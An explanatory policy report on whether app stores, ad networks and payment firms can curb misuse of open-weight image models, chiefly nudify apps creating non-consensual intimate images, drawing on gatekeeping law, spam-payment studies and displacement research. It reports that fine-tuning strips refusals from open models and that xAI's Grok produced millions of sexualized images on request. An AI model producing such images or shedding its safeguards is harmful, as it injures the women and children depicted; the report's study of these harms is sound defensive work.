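# App Stores and Ad Networks as Control Points for Misuse of Open-Weight Generative Models

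## What changes once a model's weights are public?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. After release, its developer cannot recall it or switch off a harmful use, so governments and campaigners look for other companies that can intervene. They usually turn to distribution platforms, which bring software to users. The main ones are app stores, such as Apple's App Store and Google Play, and ad networks, which place advertisements on websites, in apps and beside search results. Each is a control point, or chokepoint, meaning an intermediary that many transactions must pass through and that can refuse them.

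Platforms restricted ads for some products before generative AI. Google stopped running ads for payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due within weeks. Several large platforms banned cryptocurrency promotions. Google also barred ads for stalkerware, software that covertly monitors another person's phone, often a partner's. The best-documented misuse of generative models sold through app stores and ad networks is the nudify app, an app or site that turns a photo of a clothed person into a sexual image. If the person has not agreed, the image is synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (SNCII). The case for asking stores and ad networks to step in starts with the control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights.

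### Holding the weights

A generative model, the kind of AI that produces text, pictures or sound, is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, with a little code to run it. During training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text or images and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output is right. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of AI risks, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

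Downloading a model means copying its weights. Running it locally means doing the computing on one's own machine, so neither the request nor the answer passes through the developer's servers. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a small set of new examples, which slightly adjusts the weights and changes what the model does. People fine-tune open models to handle minority languages, to draft legal documents, and to teach an image model a particular woman's face.

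Openness comes in degrees. Some developers keep a model in-house. Others offer it through a chat app or an API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests), and a few let customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers. Customers can use these hosted models but never receive the file. Tech Policy Press pointed out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that when customers abroad use a model this way, access to a capability crosses the border.

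Publishing a model's weights gives users the file itself. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart. Users get broader access, more room to customize, and the ability to adapt and run the model locally, while the developer can neither rescind access nor monitor use. The benefits to users are why few people in this debate want to end open release altogether. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months.

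### What the developer loses

A company that hosts a model can shut off access to it. In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disabled two of its most advanced systems after the US government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply and that the models stayed offline for 18 days. The order took effect almost at once because one company controlled all access.

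*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models. If a comparable fault appeared in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to use it.

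Once the weights are public, users can also remove a model's refusals. Developers build in refusals by screening requests and answers with a separate filter, or by training the model to turn down harmful requests. Anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the filter. Trained-in refusals take more work to remove, but fine-tuning removes them, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of open text models that people have tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They argue that enough tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removal onerous.

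Account bans and monitoring fail because users have no account with the developer and send it no requests. The developer has only indirect evidence of misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests watching for abuse on comparable hosted systems and tracking publicly posted derivatives. It also covers watermarks and fingerprints, which are signals inside a model that help investigators trace its output or derivatives, but rates both as harder to maintain on open weights.

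Developers sometimes try to withdraw a model after releasing it. Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open text-to-speech model, on August 25, 2025. Eleven days later it announced that it had removed the code, explaining on the *VibeVoice* (2025) project page that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent. By then a user had posted a backup of the code and models, according to a project description on PyPI (2025), a public index of software packages.

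*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a hosting developer has, from rate limits to discontinuing the model. Once a copy of the weights is public, it treats each control as lost "with respect to that copy". A company that also hosts its own version keeps all of these controls over that version. It can also act before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples from the training data resists malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training, though it may weaken useful abilities. But Casper and colleagues judge that such filtering works best on whole scientific or engineering fields and poorly on simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Making a nude picture requires no specialist science. If the pattern carries over from text models to image models, which is an inference, filtering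 will help least with the misuse that nudify apps sell.

### From the file to the user

Someone can misuse an open-weight model without ever seeing its weights file. Several parties stand between that person and the file, and each supplies something the person lacks.

The developer usually publishes the weights on a model repository, a website where anyone can download models, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, which specializes in image models. Somebody then fine-tunes the model for a purpose the developer never intended and uploads the adapted version. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants on these two sites that were built to depict identifiable people, 96% of them targeting women, even though the sites' terms forbid such variants.

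Repositories can delete such files, and regulators have begun to pressure them. After warnings from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, Hugging Face changed its terms to require account holders to take steps to prevent their models from generating child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Deletion creates what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "a significant barrier" for many casual misusers, but it does much less to stop determined ones, who can look for a copy elsewhere.

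To turn an adapted model into a product, somebody puts the model file on a server and builds a wrapper app, which is an app or website with a simple interface, usually paid. The customer uploads a photo and presses a button. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 nudify websites and found ordinary commercial storefronts. Five of them also sold API access to their highest-paying customers, and a buyer with that access can build another storefront on the same system.

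An app or website that wraps an open-weight model restores much of the central control that open release removed. Its operator has servers, customers and often accounts, and could refuse a request as easily as OpenAI can. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, read the privacy policies of apps that paste one person's face onto another's body. Of the 98 apps whose policies disclosed how they handled face data, 81 processed it in the cloud and 17 on the phone. An outside audit cannot tell whether a given app uses an open-weight model, but the business works the same way in either case. The operator of a nudify service can refuse requests, but it has a motive not to, because it earns money from the ones it ought to refuse.

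So attention moves to the companies that the operator depends on. The wrapper needs an app store listing or at least a web address, a way to take payment, and customers, who arrive through ads, search results or links from friends. Any of these suppliers can refuse service. Civitai itself banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. eSafety can also require search engines to delist a site that ignores its directions.

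### What a store or an ad network can refuse

An app store's reviewers check each app before it is published and can reject it. The store also controls the app's listing page, age rating, position in search results, and the search suggestions that appear as a user types. It often handles payments inside the app and keeps a share. It can also remove the app, which stops new installations through the store but does not shut down the seller's server or website.

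In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, searched Apple's and Google's app stores for nudify tools. Many of the apps it found had age ratings low enough to make them easily accessible to children, and both companies earned a share of the revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Both companies removed some of the apps after inquiries. Some had appeared through autocomplete suggestions or as promoted results, according to Tech Newsday's *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing "nudify" deepfake apps* (2026). A store that sells placement in its own search results is also an ad network, so it can refuse a developer both a listing and advertising.

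An ad network controls the advertiser's account, which it can deny, suspend or tie to a verified identity, but it does not handle the product. It reviews each ad's text and picture and the page the ad links to. It also sets the targeting rules, so it can keep a type of ad away from minors or out of a country. A seller whose ads are refused can still sell the product, but loses the customers who would not have looked for it without seeing an ad.

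App stores and ad networks can act against individual offenders or ban a whole category of product. Google's payday loan rule was a category ban, so even a lender that obeyed every law could not advertise a loan of the excluded type. Reviewers enforcing a category ban do not have to judge each seller's conduct, but they still have to recognize the product, and sellers can make that hard in two ways.

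One way past app store review is to sell a dual-use app, which has a legitimate purpose but can also be used for abuse. The standard example comes from *A Stalker's Paradise*, a 2018 study of abusive relationships by Freed, Palmer and colleagues that drew on 39 survivors and 50 professionals who help them. Abusers tracked their partners with parental-control apps and "Find My Friends", which most people use innocently. Face-swap apps pose the same problem. Daffalla and colleagues tested 155 and found that 109 would put a face on a nude body without any effective safeguard, yet none of the store descriptions mentioned nudity as a use. A reviewer who reads only the listings would pass them all. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to block prohibited material, but Apple had no specific equivalent when Daffalla and colleagues wrote.

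The other is cloaking, which means showing reviewers one version of an ad, page or app and users another. An ad's link might take a reviewer to a harmless photo editor and a customer to a nudify service. Dual-use apps require judgment because their legitimate purpose may be sincere, but cloaking is plainly deceptive, so a platform that catches it has no reason to hesitate to act.

### Whom a refusal can stop

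Controls at app stores and ad networks don't affect someone who downloads the weights and runs the model at home, because that person needs no listing, sees no ad and pays nobody. If most misuse came from such people, stores and ad networks would be the wrong places to try to prevent it.

The case for control points rests on abusers who lack technical skill. Freed and colleagues coined the term "UI-bound adversary" for an abuser who works only through a device's or account's ordinary screens and menus. They found that many of the attacks survivors described were technically crude but still did great damage. Daffalla and colleagues apply the idea to AI, where a UI-bound user lacks the skill to misuse a tool except through its ordinary interface. Without that interface, this user could not run the model's weights and probably would not have them.

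The little direct evidence available suggests that many people who make deepfake nudes get the tools from app stores. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, 70% of those who admitted making such images of someone else said they had downloaded the tool from their device's app store. But only 24 respondents admitted making them, and their answers were self-reported, so the figure is a rough indication.

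One competent operator can serve thousands of customers who lack the skill themselves, and a ban doesn't take that skill away. But the operator still has to find customers and collect their money, which gives stores, ad networks and payment companies a chance to refuse service. The banned activity may then move to another channel, product label or seller, which is called displacement. When Civitai deleted its models of real people, at least 50,000 of them, its users organized to save copies, and 404 Media later found over 5,000 on Hugging Face under generic names such as "Test model". Under those names, a casual visitor looking for a particular celebrity would no longer have come across them by browsing.

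Phone users can also get around the official app store by sideloading, which means installing an app from another source. An Android owner, for example, can download an app file from the seller's website and approve the installation by hand. This extra step stops some UI-bound users and is a minor nuisance to others, and finding out which users it stops requires measurement. A nudify website is even easier to use because it runs in the browser and needs no installation. App stores cannot remove such a site, so acting against it falls to ad networks, search engines and payment companies.

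## How can we tell whether a control point works?

An app store or ad network can fail to stop misuse in several ways. The misuse may run through another channel, the reviewer may miss it, or the refusal may come after most of the damage. The seller and customers may also go elsewhere after a refusal. Lawyers and criminologists studied parts of this problem long before generative AI, and computer scientists who studied email spam ran something close to a real test of a control point.

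### When a gatekeeper can do the job

In law, a gatekeeper is a party that can block other people's misconduct by withholding its help. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when such a party should be liable for misconduct that others mainly commit and benefit from. He had in mind accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeping. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. Second, gatekeepers must lack enough incentive of their own to intervene. Third, they must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of wrongdoers' preferences and market alternatives. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden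 gatekeeping places on innocent third parties.

Nudify apps meet the first two conditions fairly easily. The images do serious harm, their sellers can be hard to find or prosecute, and a store that takes a share of an app's revenue has a weak motive to remove it. The third condition is much harder to meet, because a seller refused by the store can open a website. Whether the fourth is met depends on how well an app's misuse is hidden. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn away parties that fail a simple test, from chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor its conduct over time. A store enforcing a category ban acts as a bouncer. A dual-use app's listing may look harmless, so the store would have to act as a chaperone and monitor the app after the initial review.

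Zittrain saw that technology can remove gatekeepers altogether. By 2006, file-sharing networks had begun to work without a central website that a court could shut down. He expected regulators to turn next to software authors and ask them to write programs they could recall or change after a user had obtained them. Developers can't do this with open-weight models once users have downloaded them, which leaves regulators with whichever intermediaries remain.

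Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, argues that Kraakman's approach is too narrow for the internet. It treats the people kept out only as sources of misconduct and pays little attention to their rights, such as freedom of expression. Her objection also matters for measurement, because a store that deleted every photo editor would remove almost all nudify apps along with many legitimate ones. An evaluation of a ban should therefore count what it wrongly blocks as well as what it catches.

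### Cutting off the spammers' banks

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the weakest point in the spam trade. Spammers mostly worked on commission for affiliate programs, businesses that ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010 and matched the sites behind them to affiliate programs selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. They then bought goods from these programs and could identify the bank that received the money for 76 purchases. Only 13 banks were involved, and three of them handled payment for over 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by spam volume.

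A good control point is hard to replace, so concentration alone is not enough. One registrar, a company that sells web domain names, had registered almost 40% of the domains, but a new domain could cost less than a dollar and changing registrar was easy. Web hosting was even easier to replace. A merchant account for taking card payments took days or weeks to obtain, and few banks knowingly accepted such risky customers. The researchers therefore judged each link by how many alternatives the spammers had and how hard it was to switch. The researchers kept making purchases for another four months, during which many programs changed banks, but they found only one bank they had not seen before.

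The payments were first cut off over the following year. Brand owners had begun making test purchases and reporting the merchant accounts behind them to the card networks, which could fine the banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked the results. The researchers placed 429 successful orders with 40 affiliate programs over two years and obtained details of roughly 170 complaints. Nearly all the accounts named in complaints disappeared within 30 days.

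The programs' response is less clear-cut. McCoy and colleagues looked at the next purchase after an account went dead. Among 48 accounts that had drawn complaints, 69% of the next purchases went through a different bank, and in 21% of cases no later purchase succeeded. Among the 185 accounts that went dead without a complaint, the figures were 45% and 18%. On average, complaints made sellers change banks far more often but hardly changed how often they stopped selling.

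The average combines two trades with different results. For counterfeit software, no later purchase succeeded after 6 of 16 complaints, compared with 8 of 44 accounts that drew no complaint. Pharmacies showed no such gap. These numbers are small, but other evidence also suggests that complaints worked against software sellers. Programs announced that they were closing, and a participant in a Russian-speaking forum wrote that the sun was setting on the business. One large software maker had pursued every program and every replacement account. Two programs kept their banks by dropping that company's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about its goods.

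Complaints against pharmacies were patchier, and the trade was larger and more profitable. Pharmacies adapted by miscoding their transactions. In 2010 nearly 90% carried the correct code for medicines, but in the last two months of the study about 70% were miscoded. Some pharmacies began demanding identity documents to screen out test buyers, which also drove away real customers. One seller complained that only about a tenth of orders were going through. Changing banks was also costly, because the old bank could keep revenue it had held back to cover refunds, in many cases more than a million dollars. A seller who changes banks may still end up with a smaller, less profitable business.

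The study has a weakness that any audit of app stores will share. Sellers learned to recognize the researchers' orders, so some refusals that looked like payment failures may have been sellers avoiding a test. That would make the intervention look more successful than it was. Still, *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that cutting off payments could also limit paid services that knock websites offline.

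Apple and Google run the two main app stores, so distribution of nudify apps through stores is about as concentrated as spam payments were. But a seller can put the same tool on a website at little cost, much as a spammer could buy another domain. It is fairly safe to infer that removing a listing hurts the seller mainly through lost customers, so the effect depends on whether those customers follow the seller to the website.

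### Who moves and who gives up

Criminologists have studied the same question for decades, usually by looking at police patrols, locks and street lighting. The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which a measure also reduces crime beyond its target. This can happen when offenders overestimate how far the measure extends or decide that the crime is no longer worth the trouble.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, those evaluations included 572 checks for displacement or diffusion, counting each kind separately. They found displacement in 26% of cases and diffusion in 27%. In 13 studies that allowed a fuller calculation, displacement to other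 places was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

The 26% is the share of examinations that found any sign of movement, large or small, not the share of offenders who moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and it recommends the figures only as a general guide. Almost half of the examinations concerned movement from one place to another, and only 14% concerned a switch of target. The data also miss some movement, because offenders may go to another jurisdiction or take up crimes that few people report.

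When a crime is blocked, people who offend for money or as a career tend to look for another opportunity that pays similarly, while casual offenders more often stop. Offenders also prefer places and methods they already know, and learning new ones takes time. When banks tightened security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, with no evidence of a shift to other robberies.

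On this evidence, sellers of nudify tools are likely to move elsewhere after a ban, but a fair number of their customers are not. A teenager who finds an app through a store's search suggestions resembles the casual offender. But in the policing studies, physical distance was a large part of what kept offenders from moving, and online another tool may be one search away. It is uncertain how far those results apply online, so displacement has to be measured for each ban.

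### Four measures and a worked example

Four quantities decide how much misuse a control point prevents:

- **Coverage:** the share of all misuse that passes through the channel.
- **Enforcement rate:** the share of rule-breaking items in the channel that the platform blocks or removes, over a stated period.
- **Delay:** how long an item stays available before the platform acts.
- **Displacement rate:** the share of those caught who carry on somewhere else.

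Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 people try to make a nudified image of someone they know, and that 60 of them look for the tool in an app store. The store catches 80% of those attempts, which is 48, and does so before anyone makes an image. Half of the 48 people then find a website that does the same thing. The store has prevented 24 of the 100 attempts:

100 × 0.60 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.50) = 24

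If three-quarters of the 48 move, the store has prevented only 12. Its enforcement rate is 80% in both cases, so that rate does not reflect that one result is twice as good as the other.

Coverage limits how many attempts a control point can prevent. Even perfect enforcement with no displacement would prevent only 60 attempts, because the other 40 people never used the store. The example also suggests that reducing displacement can prevent more attempts than improving enforcement. If half of those caught move elsewhere, raising enforcement from 80% to 100% prevents 6 more attempts. Keeping enforcement at 80% and cutting displacement from a half to a quarter prevents 12 more.

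The calculation assumes that everyone who moves succeeds. If ad networks and search engines made the websites harder to find and a third of the 24 who moved gave up, the total prevented would rise from 24 to 32. Diffusion could raise it further if some of the 40 outside the store were also put off. The formula also counts all attempts equally, but someone pushed from a store to a site with no age rating and no way to report abuse may cause or suffer more harm there.

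### Why removal counts mislead

The example left out delay, and a high enforcement rate can prevent little if enforcement comes late. Suppose 100 ads for nudify tools would each get the same number of views, and the ad network removes 80 of them, but only after each has had nine-tenths of its views. This prevents a tenth of those 80 ads' views, or 8% of the total. Removing the same 80 ads after the first tenth of their views would have prevented 72%, but a transparency report would show 80 removals in either case.

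The number of removals is even less informative because some ads and apps are much more popular than others. If the 20 ads that the network missed drew most of the views, even removing the other 80 instantly would achieve little. Delays have longer-lasting effects with apps, because a removed app can keep working on phones that already have it. The useful figure is the share of views, installations or images prevented, and usually only the platforms have the data to calculate it.

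Most published numbers also describe different populations, so they can't be compared directly. An outside audit by keyword search starts with the apps that a store returns for words such as "nudify" on a given day. It can prove that banned apps got through and that ordinary users could find them. It can't measure the store's enforcement rate, because rejected apps never appear in the results. It also misses apps whose listings avoid the obvious words, like the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested. If sellers respond to a ban only by rewriting their listings, a keyword audit will wrongly record an improvement.

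A platform's removal total doesn't measure what share of the abuse it removes. The total can rise because reviewers are catching more or because more abuse is arriving, and a seller who posts the same ad fifty times can add fifty removals. Some platforms publish the share of removed items that they found before anyone complained. That share can reach 99% while most of the abuse stays up, because it counts only items the platform removed.

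Download counts measure installations, not victims or images. Most people who install a dual-use app may never misuse it, while one person may make hundreds of images. Download counts also leave out websites, so if they fall after a ban, we cannot tell whether users gave up or moved to a browser. The Thorn survey came closer to measuring coverage because it started with people who admitted making deepfake nudes, but it found too few of them to give a firm figure.

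### A fair before-and-after test

Because these counts all miss something, the best evidence on a ban would come from measuring the same thing before and after it. Measurement has to begin before the platform announces the ban, since sellers may react to the announcement. Researchers should then keep the method fixed, running the same searches from the same kinds of account. They also need to test what a sample of apps does rather than rely on the listings.

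A comparison group matters just as much. Misuse can rise after a ban that works if the market for nudify tools is growing quickly, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to the ban. A similar platform without the ban, or a similar product the ban doesn't cover, shows what would probably have happened anyway. McCoy and colleagues used accounts that drew no complaints as their comparison group, and without it their 21% effect would have looked much larger.

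Researchers must also check whether the activity has moved elsewhere. Policing studies often do this by counting crimes in a buffer zone around the treated area. In one British program, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports, 2% of 383 buffer zones showed displacement and 23% showed diffusion, meaning that crime fell there too. Online activity has no surrounding area to measure, so researchers have to choose likely destinations in advance, such as websites, rival stores and apps with blander names. They also have to keep watching for many months. The pharmacies took time to develop their miscoding and customer checks, and a study that stopped soon after the first accounts closed would have missed much of that adaptation.

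At least one measure should come from outside the platform, such as victim reports, visits to known websites or the price of the banned service. Price is useful when nobody can count the misuse directly. Google (2015) used it to judge its work against bulk account registration, reporting that it had raised the black-market price of Google accounts by 30–40%. A higher price means that sellers find the service harder to supply, but it doesn't measure how many buyers gave up.

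## How do misuse tools built on public weights reach their users?

Nudify tools reached the public before open-weight image models existed. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its history in December 2017, when Reddit users put celebrities' faces onto nude bodies with a face-swap program. Such programs took skill to run, and the results were uneven. Simple apps followed, including a 2019 undressing app with more than 95,000 active users. It worked only on pictures of women because its makers had trained it on nothing else. Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of open-weight image models, came out in 2022. After that, sellers no longer had to build their own image model and could concentrate on finding customers.

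### What the websites sold in 2024

Gibson and colleagues studied nudify websites from the customer's side. They collected names from campaign groups and from "top nudify apps" articles found through Google, and stopped when further articles listed no new sites. They found 24 sites, 20 of which still worked in July 2024. They then used the walkthrough method, in which a researcher goes through a service screen by screen as a new user would, from the landing page to the attempt to delete the account. They uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to give anyone's picture to these operators. Their results therefore describe what the sites advertised, which may be more than some of them delivered.

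Nineteen of the 20 tools specialized in undressing women, and nine offered to place the person in a sexual scene. Ten mentioned that the user needed the consent of the person in the photo, three of them only in their terms of service. None of the 20 checked whether the user had that consent.

At the cheapest paid tier, an image cost $0.31 on average, and prices ranged from $0.06 to $1. Eight sites paid affiliates for bringing in customers, and the six that disclosed their rates paid 25% to 50% of the revenue. Five sites sold API access for $20 to $299, and one of them also offered resellers a manager and a marketing plan.

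Seventeen of the 20 sites took cryptocurrency, and five of those took nothing else. Eight accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards. Four offered a 10% to 20% discount for paying in cryptocurrency. If PayPal and the card companies had refused all 20 sites in 2024, 17 could still have collected money in cryptocurrency, an option that the spammers whose banks Levchenko and colleagues traced did not have.

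### How large the trade is now

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) provides the widest recent count. It identified 181 websites in March 2026 where a user could upload a real person's photo and get a sexual image back, and it compares that total with a 2023 count by Graphika, a firm that analyzes online networks. Two other counts date from between 2023 and 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) gives the traffic to a group of nudify sites that the city attorney investigated before suing their operators in 2024. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* covers ten leading sites tracked over time by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception.

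| Period | Sites | Traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | 34 providers | Over 24 million unique visitors | Graphika, via the Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| January to June 2024 | Sites San Francisco investigated | Over 200 million visits | Los Angeles Times |
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites | Over 10 million visits | Indicator |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Ten busiest of the 181 | 161 million visits | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
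| December 2025 to March 2026 | All 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors a month | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |

The rows in the table measure different things, so they can't be read as a growth curve. Someone who returns to a site ten times makes ten visits but is one unique visitor, and a total of unique visitors across many sites counts the same person once per site. The lists of sites differ too. The institute included face-swap and image-editing sites that lacked safeguards, which probably helps explain why its ten busiest sites drew about 54 million visits a month while Indicator's ten drew about 10 million. The only like-for-like comparison, Indicator's, shows a rise of 4% over six months, which suggests that the trade held steady through 2025 despite considerable public pressure.

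Some sellers appear to run more than one site. The institute's researchers examined 28 sites closely and found at least 12 groups of sites, each with shared features pointing to a common operator.

Revenue is harder to estimate because operators publish no accounts. One site says it has paid its affiliates over $2.6 million in commissions of up to 40% of revenue. If so, affiliates alone brought it at least $6.5 million in sales. The Tech Transparency Project attributed $117 million in revenue to the apps it found in Apple's and Google's stores in January 2026, but that total includes any payments for the apps' harmless functions.

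### How customers find a site

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found that 52.5% of visits to the ten busiest sites were direct, which usually means that someone typed the address or used a bookmark. Another 25% came from unpaid search results, 16% from links on other websites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display ads.

The ads brought 4.39 million visits in three months. Even if every visit from social media had come through a paid post, advertising would account for about 6% of the total. That share may understate the role of ads in bringing in new customers, because the breakdown records how each visit began, not how the visitor first heard of the site. A customer who clicks one ad and then returns ten times from a bookmark counts as one ad visit and ten direct visits. An ad ban would mainly prevent first visits, which the data do not separate from the rest.

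Much of the promotion never passes through an ad network, so ad networks cannot refuse it, but search engines and social media companies can. Simple searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo returned nudify tools on the first page, often through articles ranking the "best" ones, one of them on a crochet website. More than 3,600 accounts on X posted links to a single tool over 7,000 times in six months. Some sites give users free credits for posting about them.

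Part of the trade also runs on Telegram, a messaging app, where the institute's researchers counted at least 36 nudify bots. These automated accounts take a photo in a chat and send back an altered one. They need no store listing because they run inside an app that people already have. Many accept payment only in Telegram's in-app currency, which users can buy through Apple's App Store or Google Play. The stores therefore handle some of the money for tools they have never reviewed, and they could stop these payments only by putting pressure on Telegram.

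Square's name or logo appeared on 39 of the 181 sites, Stripe's on 25 and PayPal's on 20, but the researchers could not confirm that these companies processed any payments. On the 28 sites they examined closely, some card payments passed through a cryptocurrency intermediary, so the card company may not recognize what the customer is buying.

None of the traffic data cover phone apps. Users nearly always get these apps through an app store, and Thorn's small survey of young people suggests that app stores are an important route for teenagers.

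### Which models do the work

The evidence that nudify services run on open weights is suggestive but thin. The San Francisco City Attorney (2024) alleged in a complaint that the sites exploit open-source image models that others have adapted to produce fake pornography. The complaint also states, as quoted by KQED, that older releases "continue to circulate online" after developers build safeguards into new ones. But according to Legal Reader, a lawyer for the city said it was unclear which programs the sites used and offered Stable Diffusion as a possibility. The pictures carry no marks that link them to a site. Operators of many of the websites that Gibson and colleagues studied described open-source models as their foundation, but these claims are self-reported. The underlying model is therefore unknown for most services, and nobody has measured what share of them use open weights.

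The evidence is much better for people who make such images themselves. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual fakes from one board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, over 41 days in early 2026. A commercial detector estimated which model had produced each file. It attributed many of the files to models that anyone can download: 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan.

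The detector cannot reliably recognize a real photograph in which only the clothing has changed, so Cui and colleagues left 2,363 such pictures, the kind a nudify app sells, out of the attribution. The board's users also differ from an app's customers, because those who make the images run the models themselves and give the results away.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, also measured demand for adapted models. Its researchers found most of them by searching Civitai for the tag "Celebrity", and users downloaded these almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four-fifths of the tagged variants were LoRAs, small add-on files that add one new subject, such as a particular face, to an existing model and can be trained on as few as 20 photographs. Under 1% carried the tags "nude" or "nsfw", while 14.5% carried "sexy". Civitai's rules forbade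 suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had reason to keep their labels mild. The researchers did not generate images with the models, and download counts don't show how many pictures each copy produced or how many were sexual.

These variants mostly serve a different purpose from nudify apps. A LoRA of an actress lets its owner generate new pictures of her from a written description. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate doesn't need a LoRA, because newer tools can directly edit a single photo of her. Cui and colleagues found a matching pattern on 4chan, where the Stable Diffusion version with the most shared LoRAs accounted for 36.4% of celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of all targets. The 15 million downloads therefore show heavy demand for fakes of famous women among people who can run a model, but they are little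 evidence of how nudify apps work.

The code behind the apps is also ordinary. Daffalla and colleagues point out that "undress" functions rely on inpainting, a technique that fills part of a picture with newly generated content, and that Photoshop offers the same technique under the name "generative fill". Joke apps and abusive ones both use face-swap code. An app reviewer who knew which model an app used would still have to test what the app allowed.

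The route a person takes depends largely on their skill. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared 282,154 comments on 4chan with 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. 4chan users swapped models and add-ons, including 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women, while Reddit users posted links to 54 commercial nudify apps. The adapted model mentioned most often on 4chan came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit.

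But people can move from one route to the other. Medeiros and colleagues linked users who teach others to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making images. Others neither learn nor visit a shop, and instead post a photo on the forum and ask a stranger to alter it for free. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, requests for pictures of non-celebrities outnumbered those for celebrities nearly three to one. A UI-bound user who loses the app still has this option, although it means exposing the request to strangers and waiting for one to accept it.

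### A hosted model as the tool

The largest known episode of this abuse involved no downloaded weights. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, runs on the company's own servers and is built into the social network X. In August 2025 xAI launched an image and video generator with an option called "Spicy", which led the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups to ask for an investigation. In December xAI let Grok edit pictures on X. Users began replying to women's photos with requests to undress them, and Grok posted the results in the same thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that in 11 days Grok produced 3 million sexualized images, a wider category than nudes, including 23,000 of children.

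*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains why the misuse of Grok on X grew so fast. An abuser previously had to find a tool, obtain a photo, generate the image in private and then post it. On X, one public reply covered all four steps, with no separate app or advertisement involved.

xAI restricted the function to paying users on January 9, 2026, and added safeguards against undressing five days later. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted over 428,000 posts from November to the start of April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them before January 11. The monthly number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and the researchers thought Grok had stopped complying.

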